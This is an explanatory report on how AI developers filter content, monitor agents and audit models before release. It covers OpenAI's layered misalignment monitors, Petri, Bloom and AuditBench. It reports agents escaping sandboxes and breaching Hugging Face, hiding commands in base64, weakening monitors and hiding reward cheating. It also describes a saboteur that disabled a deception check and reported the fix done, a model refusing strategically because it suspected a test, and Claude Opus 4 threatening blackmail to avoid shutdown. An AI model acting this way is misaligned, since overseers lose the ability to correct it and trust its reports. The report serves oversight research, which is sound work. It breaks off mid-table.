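A filter's error rates apply only to the conversations it screens. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's own report of the failure. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

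Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from the company's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

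### An openly released alternative

Outsiders can't easily repeat Anthropic's measurements because they can't download its classifiers. OpenAI's policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, is available to download, so outsiders can measure its errors on their own examples. Attackers can also practise against their own copy without anyone noticing.

A model that reads a policy every time may also filter less effectively than a trained classifier. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three filters made by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused less harmless traffic and cost less to run, partly because they used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a service with little traffic, the extra cost of reading the policy may not matter much.

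### Permitted content can still be wrong

All of these filters check whether content belongs to a forbidden category, not whether an answer is true or whether the model has done what the user asked. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy or falsely claims to have booked a flight, a weapons filter will correctly let the reply through.

Developers can train probes to detect false answers instead. But *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence identified false answers about as well as a probe, or better, in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could raise a flag before the model wrote anything.

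A model's stated confidence can be useless for this purpose. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the language model that Apple supplies to app developers to run on users' devices. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model answered 69% of them with high confidence instead of objecting. Three open-weight models of similar size did so for 7% to 26%. On ordinary factual questions, Apple's model rated its confidence at about 99 out of 100 on average, whether it was right or wrong.

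Users had little chance of spotting the errors. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, such as an answer's length and how cautiously it was worded. The classifier was barely better than guessing at telling confident wrong answers from confident correct ones.

The same model refused to summarise about 18% of harmless texts. Apple offers developers a more permissive guardrail setting, but it changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts. Pandey and colleagues state that the confident errors also persisted under this setting, although the main text gives figures only for the refusals. They did not test a stricter setting, which would probably not have helped much because a made-up fact about a harmless subject does not break any content rule.

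It worked better for an app to ask the model the same question five times and withhold any answer on which the attempts disagreed. In a test of 76 questions, this reduced confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, the accuracy of the answers the app gave rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of the questions. The method also takes five times as much computing and doesn't catch mistakes the model makes every time.

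## Monitors that review the work of AI agents

An agent can break its instructions without writing anything that a content filter would stop. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and tells it to keep customer data on the company's own machines. The agent takes three steps:

| Step | Read alone | Read with the instruction and the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a customer table into a temporary folder | Preparing for a test | Preparing for a test |
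| Compresses the folder into a file called "build-cache" | Saving disk space | The file name hides what is inside |
| Uploads "build-cache" to a public site so that a test server can fetch it | Sharing a build file | Customer data has left the company |

Programmers copy and upload data every day. A monitor can recognise that an agent broke an instruction by copying and uploading data only if it sees the instruction and both actions. Context can also show that a command that looks alarming is acceptable, such as when an agent deletes a database it created ten minutes earlier for its own test.

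Judging every step separately would also produce too many false alarms, because an agent's run often has hundreds of steps. If a checker wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Monitors therefore review transcripts, but one transcript may not be enough. A long run can exceed the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent then replaces its earlier work with a summary. If the summary leaves out the rule about customer data, a monitor that reads only the current window won't have the rule either. Work can also spread over several agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to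 others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Most monitors read the record after the agent has acted. An essay by a former OpenAI employee, *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, argues that developers should, at a minimum, log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. The author expects that stronger models will soon also need controls that can interrupt an agent while it is working. Based on public material, the author thought developers were largely not monitoring their own use of AI, even for jobs such as writing security code.

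### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

Among AI developers, OpenAI has described its monitoring of agents in the most detail. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the basic method, in which a second language model read agents' chains of thought and caught them cheating on coding tasks. The agents often stated their plan openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

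By March 2026 the company was running such a monitor on its staff's coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought, and looked for misalignment, meaning behavior that the developer or user did not intend. It gave each case a severity level, and the more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

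Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of transcripts. It raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 transcripts.

OpenAI reported that, to get around monitors, agents had encoded commands in base64, which turns readable text into strings of letters and digits. Others had called further copies of themselves to bypass a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. The company said it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming. It believed the agents were too eager to finish the task and worked around obstacles.

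One case shows how hard it can be to tell from a transcript why an agent acted as it did. After an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to answer with commands of its own, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. The monitor was right to flag this as prompt injection, which is text that tries to make its reader carry out hidden or unauthorised instructions. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused and not making a serious attempt, but some outside readers thought it was trying to make the questions stop.

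The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups and, with tens of millions of transcripts, could amount to thousands of runs. An engineer's private set-up may also have fewer restrictions than the standard one, so an agent could do more damage there.

OpenAI also said that it could not confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor missed. It found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with cases they had not reported. This is a modest test, because a monitor is most useful for catching misconduct that employees don't notice and so can't report.

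If the company's strongest model is the monitor, it may share errors with the agents it reviews, a risk that judge models also carry. Worse, a scheming model might deliberately protect its copies. An OpenAI researcher on the project acknowledged this concern and said that several monitors, including older models, read each transcript. The researcher still preferred the strongest model as the main monitor, because the misconduct seen so far came mostly from an obsession with completing the task.

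### The missing monitors in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran without its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* explains that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the isolated machines. They coordinated their work on a message board they had improvised in the package software, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials. They also reached a database of solutions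 to the test. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says customer data was not affected.

A more accurate monitor would not have changed how this incident began, because it would not have received the transcripts. OpenAI's March figure of less than 0.1% uncovered applied only to internal coding traffic. It did not include evaluations, so it did not show how much of its agents' total activity went unmonitored.

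Coverage elsewhere was also uneven. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test of the system as it stood on 21 July. The testers found that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used strong models through another internal interface, they roughly estimated 75% to 94%, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026).

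OpenAI then widened the system. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had begun monitoring full transcripts, including chains of thought, for all use of GPT-6 Astra. The model also had to pass an alignment test before it could be used more widely inside the company.

### The system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the enlarged system. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model can use tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most but not all work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

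The system has four layers, numbered from 0 to 3, and spends more computation on a case as suspicion grows. Different traffic takes different routes through them, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes:

| Traffic | Layer 0: probes | Layer 1: reviewer model | Layer 2: investigating agent | Layer 3: outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
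| Reinforcement learning of the most capable models | Skipped | All of it | What layer 1 flags | Yes |
| Internal Codex use | Skipped | All of it | What layer 1 flags | Yes |
| Evaluations | Yes | What the probes flag, plus 5% of the rest | What layer 1 flags | Yes |
| Less sensitive work | Yes | What the probes flag, plus 5% of the rest | What layer 1 flags, with direct alerts to staff | Skipped |

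Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. It does not use them on reinforcement learning runs or Codex traffic, citing their sensitivity. Perhaps they would flag so much of this traffic that they would save little work.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Probes learn from examples, and their training data cannot include misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

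The sample adds little protection by itself, because it catches only about one in twenty of the cases the probes miss. It is more useful for estimating how many cases they miss. Suppose the probes miss 20 bad transcripts in a month. On average the sample will contain one of them, and if the reviewer model flags it, OpenAI can multiply by 20 to estimate the total. The estimate is rough, since there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the sample contains none of the 20. It also leaves out any bad transcripts that the reviewer model can't identify.

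The reviewer model in layer 1 reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps it tell a mistake from deception. For example, an agent that reports an old test result as new may have lost the newer result when it summarised its work.

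For Codex and reinforcement learning, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, meaning the agent's work between receiving an instruction and replying to it. It also runs whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room in its context window. A turn can last hours, so OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

When the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in layer 2. It can read the available transcripts from before and after each summary, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It can also look up the purpose of an evaluation. This matters in cybersecurity tests, where the monitored agent may have been asked to break into a computer. The investigator has to establish whether that computer was a permitted target.

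There are two types of investigator. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need immediate intervention, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox, the closed environment in which it is supposed to work. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger, such as an agent lying about its test results.

Layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside it, such as network logs, other system records and reports of earlier incidents. For example, a transcript may show only that an agent ran an installation script, while the network log shows which computers the script contacted. The comparison can also expose a false statement in the agent's account, unless the agent has gained enough access to alter the log.

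The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. When paging is switched on, high-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Staff can read the evidence, examine the affected machines and contain the incident. Some critical alerts also pause the agent's work automatically while staff investigate.

Even if a monitor checks every 30 minutes, an agent that does something harmful just after one check could continue for half an hour before the next. If the alert takes another 15 minutes to reach somebody, that person might start reading about 45 minutes after the act. They could still interrupt an attack that takes a day, but it would be too late to stop a single upload.

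### The replay and the September escape

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that escape. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene before the agents reached outside services.

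OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a validation of it. The replay shows that the monitors can recognise this episode, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system, so this is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar episode would be. The recorded agents also could not react to being watched. An alert after 30 minutes would have helped only if somebody had read it and acted correctly, which a replay cannot test.

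In a live case in September, a model found a way to reach the internet during a training run, from an environment that should have been closed. It did so by exploiting a faulty configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models to strengthen their containment. According to The Tribune, the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

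This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors had to find a breach while it was happening and staff had to respond. But the model reached the internet before anyone knew. A single success also doesn't show how often the monitors miss breaches, since OpenAI can describe only the breaches it eventually discovered.

AI agents can weaken the monitoring system itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases in October in which agents doing internal coding work weakened parts of OpenAI's system.

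OpenAI also tests the system with simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people search for ways around it. The outside testers found several such flaws in the July version. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

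### Alerts that do not change the reward

When a monitor flags an attempt during training, OpenAI keeps the attempt in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, even if the agent cheated successfully. Cancelling the reward could teach agents to hide their cheating. OpenAI doesn't show its reward judges the chain of thought because of the same risk.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task that it cannot yet solve honestly. In 60 attempts, it tries honestly, fails and gets no reward. In 30, it cheats and describes the plan in its chain of thought, and in 10, it cheats without mentioning the plan. All 40 cheating attempts get the full reward. A monitor that reads the chain of thought catches the 30 in which the agent describes its plan. If the developer cancelled the rewards for those 30, only the 10 attempts with hidden cheating would still be rewarded, and training would make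 hidden cheating more common. If the developer kept the rewards, training would still encourage cheating, but the agent would describe it openly in three-quarters of the rewarded attempts.

OpenAI's 2025 experiments support this reasoning. Penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misconduct, and it made the models hide their intentions. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has since observed agents that kept exploiting rewards while hiding it in their reasoning.

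The policy preserves the monitor's evidence but does not correct the agent. Training keeps reinforcing cheating until somebody fixes the task so that cheating no longer earns reward. Some pressure towards concealment may also remain. If staff abandon or rework the training runs that raise the most alerts, they may keep models that raise few alerts because they hide their conduct well.

Separating the monitor from the reward also lets OpenAI run slower, more thorough investigations, because training doesn't have to wait for them to finish.

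### What happens to the findings

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. OpenAI published it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders learn about the cases OpenAI chooses to publish, and cannot calculate from six reports how common misalignment is.

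Two later OpenAI publications explain where monitoring fits among the company's other safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, assigns sandboxing to the research stage and assigns alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats monitoring as one of three ways to measure how models behave, alongside fixed tests and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring observes real work, which may include situations that no test writer thought of, but its results are harder to compare between models. If staff give a new model more difficult or less restricted work than the old one, the number of alerts can rise even though the model behaves no worse.

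### Monitoring customers' agents

A developer can read every transcript from AI agents used inside its own company. Customers may not let the developer read theirs, because those transcripts contain their code, contracts or medical records.

OpenAI has adapted its monitors for selected customers of its most capable models. When a monitor flags a case, the system can pause the conversation and show the user information about the problem, if the product supports it. Companies can also have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely receive flagged cases, so the user or the company has to decide whether the agent did something wrong, without OpenAI's experience of similar cases.

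Some of Anthropic's customers have contracts that promise zero data retention, which means that Anthropic keeps no copy of their conversations. Its safeguards for these customers screened requests one at a time, so they could miss an attack made up of harmless-looking requests. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November 2026. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's or the cloud provider's automated monitors search the stored conversations for patterns across many requests. They can detect deliberate misuse and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database.

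When the monitors find something, they write a report that contains no prompts or replies, and the customer's security team investigates. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. This protects the customer's data, but it means Anthropic needs the customer's help to find out whether an alert was correct. The arrangement looks better suited to catching a rogue agent or employee than to catching an organisation whose management is behind the misuse.

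Anthropic also uses self-assessments that Claude writes after its replies to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, the priority for human review and whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The assessment takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high priority. Anthropic says self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed.

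These results concern harmful requests from users, so they do not measure how well Claude would report its own misconduct on a harmless task. The earlier experiment with Qwen3.6-27B gives some reason to doubt that it would do this well, because a stronger outside model detected Qwen's misconduct better than Qwen did when asked.

Anthropic uses separate monitors for agents working inside the company, which review transcripts after the agents have acted. Like OpenAI, it tests these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take.

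The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed an automated monitor that reads a model's explicit reasoning, as an initial safeguard once a model might be able to undermine human control. The framework is a plan for future models and gives no alert counts or response times to compare with OpenAI's.

OpenAI wants monitoring to be compulsory for all developers of the most capable models. Lehane argues that these developers should have to monitor for misalignment and show that their safeguards work. He also wants a notification rule for cases where a model, during development or testing, breaks through another organisation's security and gains access to protected systems or confidential information. The developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

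## Automated behaviour tests before release

A monitor can review only the work that agents happen to receive. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how it would act in situations that are rare or have never come up, such as finding evidence of fraud in a client's files. Automated behaviour tests simulate those situations, and another language model plays the people and software that the tested model deals with.

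Anthropic released Petri, its tool for these tests, in October 2025 for anyone to download. Its main advantage is speed. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), recreating one experiment with the tool took about 15 minutes, while the original had taken more than an afternoon to build. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### One scenario from start to finish

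A person begins by describing a situation in ordinary language. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will report results it doesn't have might write: "The tested model is a coding agent at a firm that sells scheduling software to hospitals. Its manager needs a table of speed measurements for a meeting in an hour. The measuring program never finishes. See whether the agent fills in the table anyway."

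A second model turns this description into a simulation. Anthropic calls it the auditor, although it is part of the developer's own test. The test could then go like this:

1. The auditor model writes the agent's standing instructions, invents a tool for running commands, and sends the manager's request.
2. The agent calls the tool to start the measurement. No program actually runs. The auditor model makes up the output, here a message that the program timed out.
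3. The agent tells the manager that it has no measurements. The auditor model rewinds the conversation and tries a variation in which the folder also contains last month's results.
4. This time the agent copies last month's numbers into the table without mentioning their age.
5. A judge model reads the transcript, copies out the relevant passages, writes a summary, and scores the agent from 1 to 10 on qualities such as "user deception".
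6. A researcher sorts all the transcripts by score and reads the worst ones.

The judge model copies out passages first because Anthropic found that this made it invent far fewer details. Petri comes with 36 scoring categories. Some, such as "disappointing behaviour", are there partly to keep the others accurate. They let judge models flag something odd without marking the transcript as "misaligned", as the models had sometimes done against the rubric's instructions.

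The researcher has to check the simulation as well as the agent. If the auditor model left the date off the old results, the agent could reasonably have mistaken them for new ones. The auditor model can also write the opening words of the agent's reply and let the agent continue. This can bring out behaviour the agent would otherwise avoid, but that behaviour is weaker evidence of what the agent would do on its own.

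Auditor models also make mistakes. Early versions asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or repeatedly pressed the tested model until it misbehaved. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its role with the tested model's about 10% of the time.

### Agreement between judge models and people

Because people read only the worst-scoring transcripts, the results depend heavily on the judge model. In Anthropic's early experiments, the same judge model scored Petri transcripts twice, and the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

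*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool to Petri that measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom uses models to work out what to look for, invent scenarios, act them out and score the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. The paper also compares judge models with people.

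The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 judge models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75. A Spearman correlation is 1 if the judge model and the people rank the transcripts in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

A judge model can rank transcripts well and still be too lenient. If it gave nearly every transcript two points less than a person would, its Spearman correlation could stay close to 1, but a transcript that deserved an 8 would get a 6 and drop out of the count. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, so this is less of a worry for clear cases. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had already refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude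 models. In the Petri tests, GPT-5 also showed signs of bias towards OpenAI models, rating several of them as less misaligned than other judges did.

The choice of auditor model also affects the scores. Gupta and colleagues tested a model instructed to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 ran the conversations as the auditor, the instructed model scored only about one point higher than an ordinary model. With other auditors, the difference was about six points. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor failed to bring out the behaviour.

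### Finding planted flaws

To find out what these tests miss, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic first tried this with human auditors. It trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate the model without knowing the objective.

In 2025 the company built three AI agents for the same kind of work. The first could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal state. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The second agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third held hundreds of exploratory conversations, much as Petri does, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious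 transcripts that a person had to review.

The agents struggled with flaws including self-promotion, deliberately poor research work and code written to pass particular test cases, according to VentureBeat. Bloom later distinguished flawed models from ordinary ones for nine of ten planted behaviours, all except self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the flawed one.

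Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues later ran a larger experiment in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run, the agent could name ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

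| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A batch of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| A batch of messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A batch of continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

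For the three best tools, another model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the agent received all the results at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. The agents also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the planted behaviour without recognising its importance.

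Ordinary chat was enough to reveal flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply. Chatting often failed to reveal behaviours that depend on the situation. One model, for example, praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated everyone else normally. Another opposed AI regulation, and the agent never discovered this by chatting with one version of that model. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the model helped, because the list included "AI governance and oversight".

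Results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find than one planted by either method. AuditBench also can't measure false alarms on models without flaws, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

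### A blind test with three saboteurs

Anthropic uses Claude to help build later versions of Claude, so a model that secretly damaged this work could make its successors less safe. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide their sabotage from an audit, and mixed them with two harmless versions. They then used Petri to run about 700 scenarios, with the same settings as before a real release, which produced about 2,100 transcripts.

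Samuel Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results. He classified all five models correctly. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to harm Anthropic, and a less than 50% chance that each harmless model was.

Petri's summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The judge model had almost always flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts, but averaging obscured this. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by only about 0.04 points. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading transcripts with high scores. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's search for deception and reported that the service was fixed.

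The harmless versions behaved more erratically than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their scores alone. The experiment did not include a saboteur that tried to hide, which would be a harder test.

### Results in system cards

Anthropic publishes its test results in the model's system card before a release. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 test sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A judge model scored roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. One of Anthropic's cards groups them under headings such as cooperation with misuse, unhelpful refusals and misleading users.

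In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures. Quartz reported that it produced the fewest deceptive outputs and was the best at resisting manipulation. These are Anthropic's own results, and they compare its models with one another. They do not measure how often Opus 5 will deceive someone in ordinary use, because researchers choose many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

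### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the blind test, a simulated employee ordered one of the saboteurs to release another model without authorisation. In its chain of thought, the saboteur considered whether the order might be a test and noted that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. A judge model that saw only the refusal would have given it a good score.

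Models can become more likely to recognise tests during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. The rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Simulations contain many clues that they are not real. In some Petri transcripts, the messages had dates from before the tested model's training ended, so they could not have been live. The auditor model also doesn't write like a person. Its messages contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as messages from real chatbot users, and nearly six times as many questions.

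Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. A classifier now checks each of the auditor model's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The researchers rewrote the scenarios with more concrete details and less obvious temptations. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate of recognition by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%.

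These figures count only cases in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expects cases in which the model recognises a test without saying so to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much. Some clues also cannot be removed, because testing whether a model abuses unusual authority requires giving it that authority.

When the researchers made the tests more realistic by placing temptations later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material, some models overlooked the temptations. Scores for taking drastic action without being asked fell, partly because some models never noticed the opportunity.

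In a separate project, Anthropic gave the auditor model real system prompts, tool definitions and code, so that it had less to invent. Its simulations won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the tested models' cheating rate did not change significantly. The models may not have been adjusting their behaviour in these tests. However, the simulations still lost most of the comparisons, so enough clues may have remained for the models to recognise the tests and behave as before.

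### Scenarios nobody imagined

People supply the ideas for Petri's scenarios, because models are still poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. A narrow set of scenarios weakened Petri's result on AuditBench. Most of its standard scenarios concerned opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours did. The investigating agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 with chat alone.

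Developers have responded by writing more scenarios. Petri had 111 at its launch and 181 three months later. Models are good at producing variations on a scenario once a person has written it, but variations on a sabotage scenario won't test for flattery.

A more promising approach is to use the tested model to generate ideas for what to test. In AuditBench, nobody told the investigating agent that one model treated Anthropic's researchers differently. The agent had the model write messages as if it were the user, and some began with "I am a researcher from Anthropic". When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with lavish praise. This worked because the model had learned its bias from conversations with such users, so the method may not reveal flaws that arise in other ways.

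### From test scores to real conduct

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, criticised research on whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developer or user does not share. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes AISI's complaint that many tests for scheming "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and control conditions. AISI compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers eager to communicate with apes read too much into chimpanzees' use of signs.

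In one study, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team had closed off milder options one by one, for example by telling the model that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. He argued that the model could still have accepted being replaced. This is a fair defence of the claim that the model is capable of blackmail, but the experiment can't measure how likely blackmail is in ordinary use.

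Other researchers replied that the criticism did not apply to all such work. AISI had already said so, and had credited one study from December 2024 with a strong control condition. AISI took the risk seriously, so it wanted the research to continue with better methods.

Later experiments have used more controls, though AISI's paper may not be the reason. For Petri's launch, Anthropic tested whether models would report wrongdoing by the organisation they worked for. As a control, it added scenarios in which the organisation did nothing wrong, such as a company that secretly dumped clean water into the ocean. Models still sometimes tried to alert outsiders, though less often, so they were partly reacting to a story that sounded like a scandal. Anthropic could not have learned this from the original scenarios alone. Bloom's researchers compared flawed models with unmodified ones and repeated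 their measurements. AISI's researchers now state their hypotheses before they run an experiment.

Controls help explain why a model misbehaves in a test, but they do not measure how often it misbehaves in real use. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores are rarely meaningful, because they depend on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures in simulations, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. These are again case studies, so they show that current models can fail in these ways, but not how often.

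Real incidents can change a developer's assessment of its models after the tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited "increased uncertainty" following disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer could check its behaviour tests more directly by recording its predictions before release. For example, if a new model scores better than the old one on honesty, monitors should find fewer false reports from the new model when both do the same kind of work. If they don't, either the test or the monitor is misleading.

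## Measuring how often a checker is wrong

Suppose a developer's agents produce 10 million transcripts in a month, and 100 of them are bad. The monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts and has a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 bad transcripts and about 500,000 good ones, so only about one flag in 6,250 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reading them all would take more than 41,000 hours.

The developer therefore adds a second stage that rechecks every flag. It keeps 80% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones:

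| | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Share that is bad |
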